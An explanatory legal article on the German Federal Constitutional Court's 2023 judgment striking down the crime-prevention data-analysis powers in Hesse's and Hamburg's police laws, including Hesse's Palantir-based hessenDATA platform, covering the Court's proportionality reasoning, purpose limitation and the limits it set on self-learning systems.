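# The German Federal Constitutional Court's 2023 judgment on automated police data analysis

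## The two police laws, the software and the case before the Court

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) is a judgment on laws in two German states, Hesse and Hamburg, that let the police use special software to search, link and evaluate the data they already hold. Police in Hesse used such software thousands of times a year, while police in Hamburg had never used it. On 16 February 2023, the Court held that both laws violated the constitution where they allowed analysis as a precaution against future crimes. It declared that part of Hamburg's law void but let the same part of Hesse's continue, under conditions, until 30 September 2023 at the latest. The part of each law that allowed analysis to avert a danger stayed in force.

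### Constitutional background

Both cases reached the Court as constitutional complaints. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *What is a constitutional complaint?*, any person can lodge one to claim that a public authority has violated their fundamental rights. The Court can declare an official act unconstitutional or a statute void, but it awards no damages. It receives about 6,000 complaints a year.

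People normally have to wait until an authority applies a law to them and then go through the ordinary courts before they can bring a constitutional complaint. The Federal Constitutional Court allows a complaint directly against a statute only where no such route exists or where it would be unreasonable to insist on it, and the statute must affect the complainants personally, presently and directly. Complainants also have to meet strict requirements in the written reasons they submit. In this case, those requirements limited the review to a fraction of what the complainants had challenged.

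The right at stake was informational self-determination, the right to decide, in principle, on the disclosure and use of one's own personal data. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, does not use the phrase. The Court derived the right from Article 2(1), on the free development of one's personality, together with Article 1(1), on human dignity, in a 1983 case about a national census. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) already contained most of the argument about police analysis software. The judges pointed out that computers can store data indefinitely, retrieve it in seconds and combine it with other data into a nearly complete profile of a person, who has little control over whether the profile is accurate or how others use it. They also worried that people who expect the authorities to record who attends a demonstration may stay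 at home. Because the weight of a piece of data depends on what else it can be linked to, they concluded that under automatic processing no data is insignificant any more.

The state may interfere with the right (an "interference" is any state act that restricts a fundamental right) to serve an overriding public interest, but only if a clear statute permits it and the restriction is proportionate. Under the rule of purpose limitation, authorities may reuse personal data only within the purpose for which they collected it, unless a separate law justifies a new purpose. For example, police who hold a burglary victim's phone number because the victim reported the burglary need such a law to use it for a different purpose.

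German law also separates two jobs that the same officers do. When they help to prosecute a crime, the federal Code of Criminal Procedure applies, the public prosecutor is in charge, and the starting point is a suspicion, based on facts, that someone has committed an offence. When they avert a danger, state law applies, and the starting point is the danger itself, meaning that harm is sufficiently probable in the situation at hand. The Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Fighting Crime and Preventing Threats* explains that each of the 16 states has its own police force and police law.

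The laws in Hesse and Hamburg were police laws of this kind, but they also applied before any danger existed, when the police wanted to prevent crimes that somebody might commit later. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment, *Automatisierte Datenanalyse* (2023), Hesse's data protection commissioner warned that this blurred the line between averting dangers and prosecuting crimes. Police could then use the state law to get around the Code of Criminal Procedure, which contained no comparable power.

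### hessenDATA

In 2017 Hesse bought the program Gotham from the American software company Palantir and ran it under the name hessenDATA. The following year the state parliament created a specific legal basis by adding § 25a to the Hessian police law, the *Hessisches Gesetz über die öffentliche Sicherheit und Ordnung* (HSOG), mainly to take proper account of the right to informational self-determination. The section took effect on 4 July 2018 and was the first provision on automated data analysis in any German state's law.

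The platform joins up records that used to sit in separate systems. Three police databases feed it automatically, as Hesse's interior minister told the state parliament:

- POLAS, an information system with data from law enforcement.
- ComVor, the case management system for all proceedings. Case management data covers everyday police work, so it includes witnesses, people who file complaints and people in traffic accidents.
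- CRIME-ST, which stores "preventive" data for future investigations.

The system copies the relevant data to the platform and synchronises it regularly. The minister said this also ensures that the police meet deletion deadlines. The system also uses telephone traffic data, including data from radio cell queries, which identify the phones that were connected to a particular mast. The police also analyse the contents of seized phones and messages from an internal system that works roughly like e-mail. The data protection commissioner told the Court that the radio cell queries alone produce millions of pieces of data, most of them about people who have nothing to do with the offence.

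Other sources were not automatically connected to the platform. Within legal limits, the police could request data from other states, the federal authorities or foreign countries and load it into the platform. In individual cases they could also load the results of telephone tapping or the bugging of homes and, with a prior court order, data from social networks. The platform had no direct link to the internet, and the police did not use data from the domestic intelligence services.

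Any police workstation in Hesse could technically reach hessenDATA, but only specially trained staff, most of them criminal investigators, could open and use the data, and their access rights depended on their unit. At the hearing on 20 December 2022, the Hessian interior ministry said 2,099 people had access. The Federal Constitutional Court noted that they used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year. Some 2,000 of those cases served to avert dangers and the other 12,000 were precautions against crime, so about six in seven rested on the power that the judges later found unconstitutional.

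A Hessian official gave an example in court of how the police use the software. According to DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023), the police arrested a man suspected of blowing up cash machines after the software showed that a certain car had been near several of the crime scenes. Officials also cited the investigation of the "Reichsbürger" network, some of whose members faced charges of plotting to overthrow the government.

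The government had justified its 2018 bill by arguing that many police IT systems were unconnected, each with its own permitted purposes, users and types of data, so important signs of dangers and coming crimes stayed hidden. The bill's explanatory memorandum cited the murders committed across Germany by the neo-Nazi group NSU (National Socialist Underground) as a case in which information had not flowed properly between the authorities. Before the Court, Hesse added that terrorists and organised criminals increasingly use digital media, which produces a growing amount of data in ever more formats that officers can hardly search by hand, especially under time pressure. The judges largely accepted these arguments. According to the Court's press release on the judgment, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the aim was legitimate and the laws were suitable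 and necessary to achieve it. The remaining dispute was whether the conditions for using the software were strict enough for the burden it places on people.

### The text of the two laws

Hamburg's provision, § 49 of its police data processing act (*HmbPolDVG*), took effect on 24 December 2019 and is nearly identical to Hesse's. Both provisions allow the police to run automated analysis on stored personal data "in justified individual cases" on either of two grounds.

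The crime-prevention power permits analysis as a precaution against the offences listed in § 100a(2) of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which are serious crimes for which investigators may tap telephones. Its wording does not require a danger. The danger-aversion power applies only when there is a danger to the existence or security of the Federation or a state, to the life, limb or liberty of a person, or to property of significant value whose preservation is in the public interest. Hesse also included cases where equally serious environmental damage is likely.

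The two laws use nearly identical wording to set out what the software may do. The police may establish relationships between persons, groups, institutions, organisations, objects and things, filter out insignificant information, match incoming information to known facts, and evaluate stored data statistically. The list is not exhaustive, because it is introduced by "in particular". A third paragraph requires the head of the police authority, or a deputy, to order the introduction of such a system and any major change to it, after consulting the state's data protection commissioner. In urgent cases the consultation can follow later. Hesse had issued five general orders by June 2019, each covering a broad field of crime, and issued none after that. Its commissioner complained that the duty to consult had become meaningless, since the police went on using the platform under those five orders.

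Hamburg's law deliberately differs from Hesse's in two ways. It covers only data in "police filing systems", while the Hessian law refers simply to stored data. And after hearing experts, Hamburg's parliament replaced the word "analysis" (*Datenanalyse*) in the draft with "interpretation" (*Datenauswertung*), chiefly to make clear that the police would not use intelligent, possibly self-learning algorithms that assess content on their own. Hamburg's interior senator had assured the parliament that nobody was planning "predictive policing", the use of software to forecast crime. The senator described the tool as a better way of searching existing files for matches and connections, much as detectives had always done. The city's data protection commissioner doubted that the new word could rule out data mining, and the Court did not find the wording clear enough either.

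Hamburg never applied the provision. By its own account, it made no attempt to build a platform like hessenDATA. Bavaria later signed a framework contract with Palantir that allowed other states to obtain the product without running their own tender, but Hamburg had not decided whether to do so when the case came to court.

### The complainants and the hearing

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil rights organisation that brings test cases, supported both complaints. It filed the Hessian complaint together with the Humanist Union, an association of computer scientists and a data protection group from the Rhine-Main region. The Court received it on 2 July 2019. According to GFF's *Police Act and Constitution Protection Act Hesse*, the complainants included the lawyer Seda Başay-Yıldız, the internet industry representative Klaus Landefeld and Silvia Gingold, a retired teacher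 whom the domestic intelligence service had watched since her youth. GFF counts seven complainants, while the judgment lists five.

The Hamburg complaint followed in November 2020, with six complainants. GFF's *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution* names an activist, the defence lawyer Britta Eder and several journalists, and lists the German Journalists' Union among the partners. Two law professors represented the complainants, Tobias Singelnstein in the Hessian case and Sebastian Golla in the Hamburg case.

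Besides analysis software, both complaints originally challenged new powers for the states' domestic intelligence services, including the use of "state trojans", spyware that the authorities install on a person's device. In September 2022 Singelnstein (2022) withdrew several points of the Hessian complaint, and in November the Court split off other parts of both cases, leaving only § 25a and § 49 for this judgment.

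At the hearing the judges listened to the complainants, both state governments, the data protection commissioners of Hesse, Hamburg and the Federation, and Constanze Kurz of the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club. Much of the argument was about whether the software does something new. Hamburg's justice ministry compared an automated query to an officer looking something up in a file, and rated the interference as moderate at most. The Hessian State Chancellery also said that hessenDATA only brings together lawfully stored data and displays the connections it already contains. The complainants answered that linking so much data creates new knowledge, even profiles of someone's personality and social life, and that it covers many people who have given the police no reason to look at them. According to GFF, a shared address or football club can be enough for the software to link two people.

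The commissioners mostly sided with the complainants. Hesse's commissioner had inspected how hessenDATA was used in practice and considered § 25a unconstitutional. Hamburg's commissioner shared most of the complainants' concerns, and the federal commissioner had doubts about both laws.

GFF reported that Hessian officials repeatedly assured the judges that hessenDATA used no artificial intelligence. But the case concerned the statutes, which did not limit the technology the police might adopt later. That week, DW's *Germany* (2022) reported that experts disagreed over whether even the existing system amounted to predictive policing.

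### What the Court did not examine

The Federal Constitutional Court admitted the complaints only on the threshold of the crime-prevention power, meaning the facts that must exist before the police may use it. On everything else, it found that the complainants had not sufficiently shown a possible violation of their rights. For the most part, they had said too little about what the constitution requires. They had also not explained why other provisions, above all the states' general police and data protection law, did not already contain the safeguards they found lacking. Hesse's State Chancellery had emphasized such provisions, citing existing duties to inform people, log queries and delete data.

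The judges therefore did not review whether the interests that the laws protect are weighty enough. They also did not review the rules on transparency, legal protection and oversight, including whether these suffice for complex data matching and self-learning systems. The Hamburg complainants had asked for independent technical checks on such systems, both before the police introduce them and while they are in use. The danger-aversion power stayed in force, though the Court had not approved it.

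The Court did not examine purpose limitation either, although the judges had pressed the point at the hearing. Both laws let the police process very large amounts of data, essentially without distinguishing it by origin or original purpose. The Court observed that other rules would then have to secure the purpose limits, and that in practice the police would probably have to label their data by origin. Both states had labelling rules, with exemptions, but according to GFF the police did not label the origin of the data at all at the time. The Court expressly left open whether that was compatible with the constitution.

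## How the Court measures the intrusion

The remaining dispute concerned proportionality in the strict sense, which compares the burden on the people affected with the reasons for imposing it. A more serious interference requires stricter conditions, so the Federal Constitutional Court had to establish how serious the interference is when police run an automated data analysis. It looked first at the reuse of previously collected data and then at what the analysis adds.

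### Reusing data the police already hold

In the Court's view, whenever the police run an analysis, they interfere with the informational self-determination of everyone whose personal data goes into it, because they use the data beyond the occasion that led them to collect it. Hesse had stressed that its police had lawfully stored everything in hessenDATA, but the further use needs its own justification under the rules of purpose limitation.

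An authority stays within the original purpose if it uses the data for the same task, to protect the same legal interests and to prevent or prosecute the same offences as under the statute that allowed the collection. It then does not have to show again the danger or suspicion required to collect the data, and officers may use the data as a lead. In the judges' view, this does not permit speculative use, because the new use must still serve the same task and protect the same interests.

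Any other use is a change of purpose. If the data comes from intrusive surveillance, the law that permits the change must pass the test of "hypothetical recollection". Under this test, the constitution would have to allow the police to collect the same data again, for the new purpose, by comparably intrusive means. For example, officers who secretly watch a suspect for weeks to prevent a bombing could not later use the results to look for shoplifters, because the police may not watch anyone for weeks over shoplifting.

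The test requires the new purpose to be comparably important, but the police do not need the same degree of danger or suspicion as they did for the original collection. It is enough that, in the individual case, the data gives them a specific basis for investigating comparably serious offences, or for averting dangers that threaten comparably weighty interests at least in the medium term.

Data from bugged homes and remote searches of computers is an exception. Because these measures are so intrusive, the police may reuse the data, even for the same purpose, only if there is an acute or at least an identifiable danger. A danger is identifiable when specific facts point to a foreseeable type of harmful event and to identifiable people involved.

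Analysing data that another authority collected and passed on always counts as a change of purpose, even if the data is now stored in the police's own system. Without labels, officers who search a platform with records from many sources cannot tell which of these rules applies to a record.

### New knowledge from old files

The judges saw nothing unusual in police combining information from different sources, which detectives have always done. But software can process amounts of complex data that no team of officers could read. A multi-stage analysis can cast suspicion on someone nobody suspected before. The software can also fill gaps in what the police know about a person with assumptions about the people and things around them, sometimes based only on correlations. The result can come close to a full profile of that person.

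Purpose limitation does not fully address this problem, because it concerns how and why the police obtained the data. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, the principle dates from a time when people did most of the checking and linking, so staff time limited how much the police could find out. The software is meant to remove that limit. The judges considered this legitimate because it makes police work more effective, but it also exposes people to new risks. Depending on the system, the police could obtain profiles of someone's movements, behaviour and relationships that manual searches could never produce. An analysis can therefore be a separate interference, potentially heavier than the original collection of the data, and it then needs additional justification.

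In *Counter-Terrorism Database Act II* (2020), the Federal Constitutional Court held that data mining makes the use of a database shared by police and intelligence services a more serious interference. In its 2023 judgment, the Court applied this reasoning to the ordinary records of state police forces. According to *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* (Bergemann and Kinz, 2026), it has been settled since the 2023 judgment at the latest that automated data analysis is a considerable interference in its own right.

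The severity of the intrusion can vary a great deal. If the police run a simple comparison on a small amount of data from narrowly defined sources, the additional burden is minor, and purpose limitation may be enough to justify it under certain circumstances. As the technology becomes more powerful, the analysis has less to do with the original data collection, and purpose limitation justifies less of it.

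The Court first assessed the severity of the intrusion by criteria it also uses for other kinds of surveillance: how many people a measure affects, whether their own conduct prompted it, what disadvantages they have to fear, and whether the police act in secret. For data analysis, the judges also considered what kind of new knowledge it produces. The intrusion is more severe if the results are especially private or reconstruct someone's habits over a long period. It is also more severe if people who have nothing to do with a crime are more likely to become targets of further investigation. The judges noted that automation may help prevent discrimination but can also amplify it.

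Legislators can influence most of this through two kinds of rules, on the data and on the methods.

### The data scale

Electronic processing is intrusive largely because it copes with quantities that nobody could handle by conventional means. Every rule that keeps data out therefore tends to make the interference lighter. The type of data also matters in its own right, since some kinds reveal more about a person than others. The judges described a range of possible limits:

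| Aspect | Lighter interference | Heavier interference |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Data that police in the same state collected | Data from foreign authorities, intelligence services or social networks as well |
| Original collection | No data from especially intrusive measures | Data from such measures included |
| Offences | Only data necessary to prevent narrowly defined offences | Data for preventing serious crime in general |
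| People | Suspects in sufficiently serious cases and their close contacts | Witnesses, victims and other uninvolved people as well |
| Retention | Short storage periods | Large stocks of telephone traffic data kept for a long time |
| Type | No biometric data | Biometric data included |
| Feeding | Officers add files by hand for each analysis | The platform takes in files automatically |
| Internet | No connection | Direct connection |
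| Access | A few qualified officers, for precisely defined purposes | Many users with broad access |

Some of these limits work indirectly. For example, if only a few people may use the platform, they will probably run fewer analyses and process less data. Limits on telephone traffic data are mandatory if a platform can draw on large amounts of it, especially from radio cell queries. The law must then substantially restrict how much the police may collect and set a maximum storage period.

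A search burdens some people in the data more than others. Most people whose records the software searches have nothing to do with the case, but the comparison takes seconds, and if there is no match, the police do nothing further. In the judges' view, this makes the interference less severe, even when the software searches a vast number of records.

Bergemann and Kinz consider the choice of datasets the most important way to control the severity of the intrusion. They find it hard to understand why legislators have made so little use of it since the judgment.

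### The method scale

A simple comparison, in which an officer enters a person's details and the system finds matching records, is among the lighter interferences. The interference becomes more serious as the software performs more steps and connects more datasets. It is lighter if the software may take only a limited number of pre-programmed steps before a human has to intervene.

Open searches are more intrusive than searches based on the facts of a case. Police usually search with a profile based on what they know about a case and what they suspect. In an open search, the software may instead look for statistical anomalies in the data, link them automatically to other datasets and produce information that the police had no reason to look for. When no danger is known yet, such a search is more likely to find something because it is not tied to the facts of any case. But the connection between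 a person and a danger emerges only during the processing, so someone who did nothing to attract suspicion can end up under investigation.

The Federal Constitutional Court held that police may not search large amounts of personal data for unknown patterns unless specific grounds in the individual case prompt the search or rules limit the methods. If a law allows statistical searches of large datasets, it must also ensure that the data is good enough and that its selection does not distort the results or discriminate against anyone.

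Severity also depends on what the software produces. The interference is generally less serious if the software only identifies dangerous places than if it produces information about particular people. It is especially serious if the software evaluates what it finds instead of only showing matches, above all if it rates how dangerous a person is. A rule that leaves the final decision to an officer may not remove this problem. *Gesetz zur Reform des Berliner Polizei- und Ordnungsrechts*, an expert statement by the law scholar Jonas Botta for Berlin's state parliament, warned that even a machine's preparatory assessment can anchor the judgment of the person who decides.

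The intrusion is also more severe if the error rate is higher or if it is hard to trace how the software reached a result. If nobody can find and correct mistakes, people cannot defend themselves effectively in court and supervisors cannot do their job. But a law can make the intrusion less severe by setting conditions on how the police may use the results.

The judges did not assign fixed weights to these factors, so a legislator cannot simply add them up. In his slides *The German Federal Constitutional Court's 2023 Judgment on Automated Data Analysis*, the law professor Dominik Brodowski (2024) listed the ambiguity of the balancing test as a feature of the judgment, but noted that the decision gives legislators some barriers and guidance.

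### Self-learning systems

The judges discussed artificial intelligence separately, using the term "self-learning systems". Ordinary software applies search profiles that officers have developed from their experience of crime. A self-learning system automatically refines these profiles or creates new ones, then combines them in further stages of the analysis. It can therefore go beyond finding connections and produce its own assessments, including far-reaching assumptions about a person.

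Such assumptions can be hard to check. As the system learns, it may drift from its original programming until nobody can reconstruct why it produced a particular result. The judges cited *Ligue des droits humains*, a June 2022 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on airline passenger data. They feared that state oversight of the technology could become impossible.

The judges also saw a risk in software from private companies or foreign states, because third parties could manipulate or access data unnoticed. This was a general warning, not a finding about Palantir. They considered it a particular challenge to prevent discriminatory algorithms from emerging and being used.

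The judges did not ban police from using self-learning systems, but they required special procedural safeguards to make up for the loss of scrutiny. A state that wants to allow analysis before any identifiable danger exists must rule out self-learning systems by statute.

Even a rigidly programmed system that does not use machine learning can be too complex for its users or the people affected to follow. Botta pointed out that the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act defines AI to include some systems that do not learn, so a ban on learning systems does not cover all AI.

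### Both laws at the heavy end

The Court then applied these criteria to § 25a in Hesse and § 49 in Hamburg. Neither provision specified which datasets the police could use or distinguished between suspects and other people. Former offenders, for example, remained in the analysis even if nothing suggested that they would offend again.

Hamburg's restriction to "police filing systems" did not lessen the intrusion. The term covers any structured collection of personal data, whoever originally gathered it, and the police can create new collections at short notice.

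This mattered a great deal for case management data, which covers many witnesses and accident victims. At the hearing, the judges asked how the police make sure that a given record offers a specific basis for further investigation, as the general rules on changing the purpose of data use require. The Hessian interior ministry gave an answer under which this requirement would exclude hardly any records. It said that, from a criminological perspective, one could never rule out that a record might help to prevent the crimes in question, and that nobody in the system was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because anyone with an entry was by definition involved.

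It was also unclear whether the requirement applied. In their written statements, the Hessian and federal data protection commissioners had assumed that case management data was exempt, but at the hearing the Hessian commissioner and the ministry agreed that the general principle of purpose limitation did apply. Hamburg's lawyer argued that § 49 could be read as a complete exemption from purpose limitation, and the judges did not find this reading unreasonable. Because the rules were so uncertain, they could not make the interference noticeably lighter.

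Radio cell queries raised a similar problem. The federal commissioner said that each query delivers around 100,000 pieces of data, and the Hessian commissioner reported that two years of queries were accessible. The ministry replied that the police used traffic data and data from other especially intrusive measures only to avert dangers, not under the crime-prevention power. The judges accepted that this limited the data in practice, but § 25a contained no such limit, and they doubted that the police could reliably enforce it.

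One reason was that the police did not label their data, and could not have labelled it in the case management system. They also did not filter that system's data before an analysis, because they wanted all of it, including entries too new to appear in any other police system. It therefore remained unclear how they could keep out a new entry based on, say, a tapped phone call. Hesse's graduated access rights could in principle have helped to enforce the purpose limits, but no law required them.

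The two laws left the choice of methods just as open. Both states already had separate provisions for simple data comparison, which suggested that the new powers went further. Their wording allowed data mining, open searches, self-learning systems and machine assessments of how dangerous a person is. Hamburg's change of wording did not prevent this, since § 49 still listed aims that require data mining. The Federal Constitutional Court concluded that both laws permitted potentially very serious interferences. The police could create comprehensive profiles of people and groups with a single click, and a wrong result could turn many uninvolved people into suspects.

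Hesse and Hamburg objected that the police did not go nearly that far, did not intend to, and could not with current technology. The judges saw no need to check whether this was true, because the intrusion is measured by what a law permits, including what may become possible only as the technology develops. Legislators who want a narrower power have to write the limits into the law.

The judges therefore did not decide how serious the interference was in hessenDATA's everyday use. The practical reason for this demanding approach is that a police force can buy new software or change its internal rules without asking parliament, and the people affected will usually not find out.

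### Is the data pool itself an interference?

The Court measured how severely an analysis intrudes on fundamental rights. In *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* (September 2026), Botta argues that police already interfere seriously with these rights when they merge their databases into a permanent pool, before anyone has run a search. The pool contains data on victims, witnesses and uninvolved people as well as suspects. According to Botta, the existing and planned laws set neither a threshold for including someone's data nor a limit on how long it may stay there, and this alone makes them unconstitutional.

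Botta had made a similar argument in the Berlin statement, adding that the judges in 2023 evidently had in mind a separate merger of data for each case. This point goes back to the federal data protection commissioner, Specht-Riemenschneider (2024), who objected to a federal bill in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung*. The bill's drafters had argued in the explanatory memorandum that, for technical reasons, the merger had to be independent of the individual case and of any threshold, because the police could not otherwise analyse the data quickly. The commissioner warned that anyone who reported a burglary would end up in the database, for at least ten years if the police never solved the case. She wrote that the Court had not mentioned a permanent database and had apparently assumed that the police merged the data at the time of each analysis.

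The Federal Constitutional Court knew that hessenDATA relied on a standing pool of data. The Court noted the system's automatic, regularly synchronised feed when it set out the facts. It also treated adding files by hand for each analysis as a way to reduce severity, which makes sense only if the judges had the automatic alternative in mind. It treated the pool as a factor in how severe the analysis was and did not examine it as a separate interference.

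However, the judges' silence on the conditions for building the pool does not imply approval, because they reviewed only the threshold of the crime-prevention power. Some of their reasoning also supports Botta. They thought a search intrudes less on people without a match because it is over in seconds and has no consequences for them, but in a permanent pool, those people's data stays available for the next search.

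A later decision strengthens the argument that storage needs its own limits. In its *Judgment of 1 October 2024* (2024) on the Federal Criminal Police Office, the Federal Constitutional Court held that police must in principle delete data once they have concluded the case for which they collected it. The Court also found a rule on data retention partly unconstitutional (*Certain powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office for data collection*, 2024). Botta's Berlin statement cites that judgment on how serious it is when police secretly store data as a precaution.

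The states could reply that separate storage limits would add less than Botta suggests. Hesse's interior minister said that synchronisation carries deletions over to the platform. If so, the pool keeps the copied records no longer than the original databases do. But this does not address the objection that a witness's data enters the pool without any threshold. The 2023 judgment leaves room for a court to treat that entry as a serious interference in itself, but does not establish that it is one.

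## What a statute must contain: thresholds and limits on data and methods

The Federal Constitutional Court allows more than one model for a law on automated data analysis. A state can give its police large amounts of data and powerful methods if it demands strong grounds for every analysis, or it can restrict the data and methods and let the police act earlier. The grounds for an analysis have two parts, the threshold and the importance of the interest the police want to protect.

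### The graduated scheme

| What the law permits | Facts required | Interest protected |
|---|---|---|
| Serious interference | Identifiable danger | Particularly weighty |
| Less serious interference, with a danger | Identifiable danger | At least considerable weight |
| Less serious interference, before a danger | Less than an identifiable danger | Particularly weighty |
| No deeper insight than manual work could give, or a search for places only | Purpose limitation may be enough | Purpose limitation may be enough |

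If an analysis can seriously interfere with people's rights, the police must meet the same conditions as for intrusive covert surveillance. There must be an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, meaning a person's life, limb or liberty, or the existence or security of the Federation or a state. Valuable property counts only in a narrow sense, which includes essential infrastructure. Instead of naming these interests, parliament may list offences of corresponding weight that the police may use the analysis to prevent.

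If there is an identifiable danger, the police may use a less serious interference to protect interests of at least considerable weight, for example by preventing offences of at least considerable significance. If there is no such danger yet, a less serious interference is allowed only to protect particularly weighty interests. A crime-prevention power relies on this second option because it is meant to let the police act early.

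Purpose limitation alone may justify an analysis if the law restricts data and methods so tightly that the police learn no more about people's lives than they could realistically find out without the software, though more slowly. The standard is what the police could realistically do because, in theory, enough officers could read every file. Purpose limitation alone may also suffice if the software only identifies dangerous or endangered places and produces no information about people.

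Even at this lowest level, the constitution does not allow the police to analyse personal data for crime prevention without grounds. The rules of purpose limitation ensure that there are grounds at this level.

### When a danger is identifiable

The Court took its definition of an identifiable danger from an earlier judgment on the Federal Criminal Police Office. An identifiable danger can exist earlier than a danger in the ordinary sense, when the police cannot yet foresee how events will lead to harm, but it has several requirements:

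- Specific facts must support the forecast in the individual case. General experience, such as the knowledge that burglars often strike again, is not enough by itself.
- The facts must show at least what type of event is coming and that it will happen within a foreseeable time.
- They must also show that particular people will be involved. The police do not need a name, but they must know enough about these people to aim the measure at them and largely confine it to them.
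- The event must threaten an interest that the law protects.

For example, the police may learn that a man who has threatened his town's mayor has bought a gun and is asking when the mayor will next speak in public. They know what kind of attack to expect, roughly when and from whom, but not exactly how he might carry it out.

The requirement to know who is involved is especially hard to meet for data analysis, because police often want the software to find people they do not yet know about. If they suspect that someone is planning an attack but have no idea who, they do not meet the threshold, unless harm is so probable that there is a danger in the ordinary sense.

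### What parliament must write itself

A state that wants its police to analyse data before an identifiable danger exists must make the interference substantially less severe. Under the German constitution, parliament has to decide the essential points of such a restriction by statute. For automated data analysis, the statute must settle the following:

- It must specify which datasets the police may include and how far the platform may take them in automatically. If the statute does not list the datasets exhaustively, it must ensure that published regulations do. The Court set no maximum number.
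- Unless the data is very narrowly limited from the start, only certain qualified officers may have access, and only for the purposes that the statute allows. Technical and organisational barriers must back up this rule.
- The police may not include data from bugged homes or remote searches of computers.
- They may include data from other serious intrusions, such as telephone tapping, only if it passes the test for a change of purpose, which requires a specific lead in the individual case.
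- The statute must limit the degree of automation, for example by restricting whether the software may take its own results and match them with further datasets.
- It must explicitly exclude self-learning systems.

The rules on intrusive data must also work in practice, so the police must label or separate such data before the analysis. The complainants' lawyer in the Hessian case had feared that the police would identify it only afterwards. Until a state can reliably keep this data out, its police may not use the power for crime prevention at all. This was a serious obstacle for Hesse, whose case management system could not label data at the time.

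Parliament can add further limits on data and methods, but these lower the threshold only if the statute contains at least their basic features. A police force does not meet this requirement by voluntarily limiting its platform to simple matching.

Parliament can also rely on restrictions in existing data protection law, but the police and the public must be able to recognise that these apply to data analysis and what they mean in practice. Three months after the judgment, the DSK, the conference of Germany's independent federal and state data protection authorities, argued in *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023) that the general provisions for police and intelligence services do not adequately account for complex methods of analysis, at least where these can intrude deeply on people's rights. The authorities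 therefore called for separate legal bases in which parliament itself limits the data and methods.

### What the administration may add

The judges accepted that the rules are highly technical and need frequent updating, so parliament may leave some details to government regulations or to the police's own administrative rules. For example, a statute could name the datasets and the types of offence, while an administrative rule describes how the platform filters out data from telephone tapping.

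The statute must require the administration to write such rules in general terms, document them and publish them. According to the Court, Hesse had not published its access rules for hessenDATA in this way (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2023).

The judges insisted that the criteria be published because courts rarely get to review these analyses. Court rulings usually clarify a vaguely worded police power over time, as the people affected by it sue. But people generally do not notice when police analyse their data, so they do not sue. Published criteria are meant to compensate for this by binding the police to rules they set in advance and letting data protection officers check individual analyses against those rules.

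For this oversight to be effective, the police must explain in writing, in each case, why they are analysing certain datasets to prevent certain offences. The judgment's German text requires independently formulated reasons, which suggests that ticking a box or copying a standard text is not enough. Since there may be many analyses, a state can divide the oversight between its independent data protection commissioner and data protection officers within the police, who can check random samples. If the software performs complex matching, the state must also guard against the errors typical of such systems, and its law may have to provide for monitoring how the software develops.

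Transparency, legal protection and oversight are necessary at every level of the scheme, even where purpose limitation alone justifies the analysis. The Court did not set out detailed requirements for them.

### The exclusion of self-learning systems

A statute must exclude self-learning systems if it relies on a less severe interference to let the police use data analysis before an identifiable danger exists. This duty is easy to mistake for a general ban on police AI. Brodowski's slides, for example, list it among the safeguards that a generic legal basis needs, without mentioning the threshold. In the German text, the Bundesverfassungsgericht wrote that a statute must exclude such systems *dafür* ("for this purpose"), referring to the preceding paragraph's aim of making the interference less severe to allow this earlier use. The English translation omits the word, although the context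 is the same.

A statute that adopts the lower threshold must therefore exclude self-learning systems. If a statute requires an identifiable danger to particularly weighty interests, the judgment does not oblige the state to exclude these systems, but the statute must still provide the special procedural safeguards that the judges demanded for them. The judges did not say whether the exclusion also applies if a statute requires an identifiable danger but protects interests of only considerable weight.

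The DSK reported from its members' supervisory work that authorities were already using complex forms of data analysis to prosecute crimes and avert dangers, and that some systems were based on machine learning.

The Court also left open whether a law with the strict threshold has to limit data and methods at all. This matters for the danger-aversion powers in Hesse and Hamburg, which had the same open wording as the parts under review. Some of the reasoning helps the states, since the judges said a strict threshold can reduce the risks of open searches and generally treated strict grounds as the counterpart to a broad power. But some limits apply regardless of the threshold, such as restrictions on telephone traffic data when a platform draws on large amounts of it.

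### Why both laws failed

Hesse and Hamburg had not meaningfully restricted the data or methods, so their crime-prevention powers needed the strict threshold of an identifiable danger. The Federal Constitutional Court found that the condition in both laws, a "justified individual case", fell far short of this threshold.

The laws also defined prevention very broadly. It included preparing to prosecute future crimes, so the police could analyse data to gain knowledge for investigations that did not exist yet. Hamburg argued that the words "justified individual cases" ruled this out, but the judges considered the statutory definition too clear to be read that way. Hesse's definition referred to "expected" offences, but this did not rule it out either, because the definition was meant to extend police work beyond specific crimes.

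The meaning of "individual case" was unclear. Hesse's interior minister had told the state parliament that it could be a "procedure or project" linked to an investigation. At the hearing, the ministry said that the police checked the conditions before each analysis. Even on this stricter reading, the requirement only prevented searches with no starting point. The judges compared it to an investigative lead, a much lower threshold than an identifiable danger. The word "justified" added nothing, since the ministry did not take it to mean that officers had to write down their reasons.

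Both governments pointed out that the Court had accepted an "individual case" requirement in other security laws. The judges agreed, but noted that some of those laws already required a danger and did not authorise particularly serious interferences. Others concerned less intrusive measures by intelligence services, which must always protect particularly weighty interests.

#### Hesse's two-step practice

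Hesse also told the judges that its police applied a narrower test than the law required. First, someone must already have committed a listed offence, or facts must support the suspicion that someone has. Second, the police must expect similar offences in the future. This test mainly suits serial crimes, such as blowing up cash machines. The police can base their forecast on the suspicion about the earlier crime, but they may not use a preventive power to solve that crime.

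The judges thought that such a test could restrict the power, but they heard two different accounts of the second step. In one, officers examined the circumstances of the particular crime to decide whether more would follow. In the other, the police had identified whole fields of crime and always assumed that further offences in them were imminent. The second approach restricts the power much less, because every suspected offence in such a field leads to the same forecast. The judges could not examine the practice more closely because Hesse had not published any documentation of it.

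An analysis is also disproportionate if it includes data that from the outset cannot contribute to its purpose. The judges doubted that the police checked for such data, because the ministry held that practically any record might help. They could also hardly imagine how anyone would check so many records.

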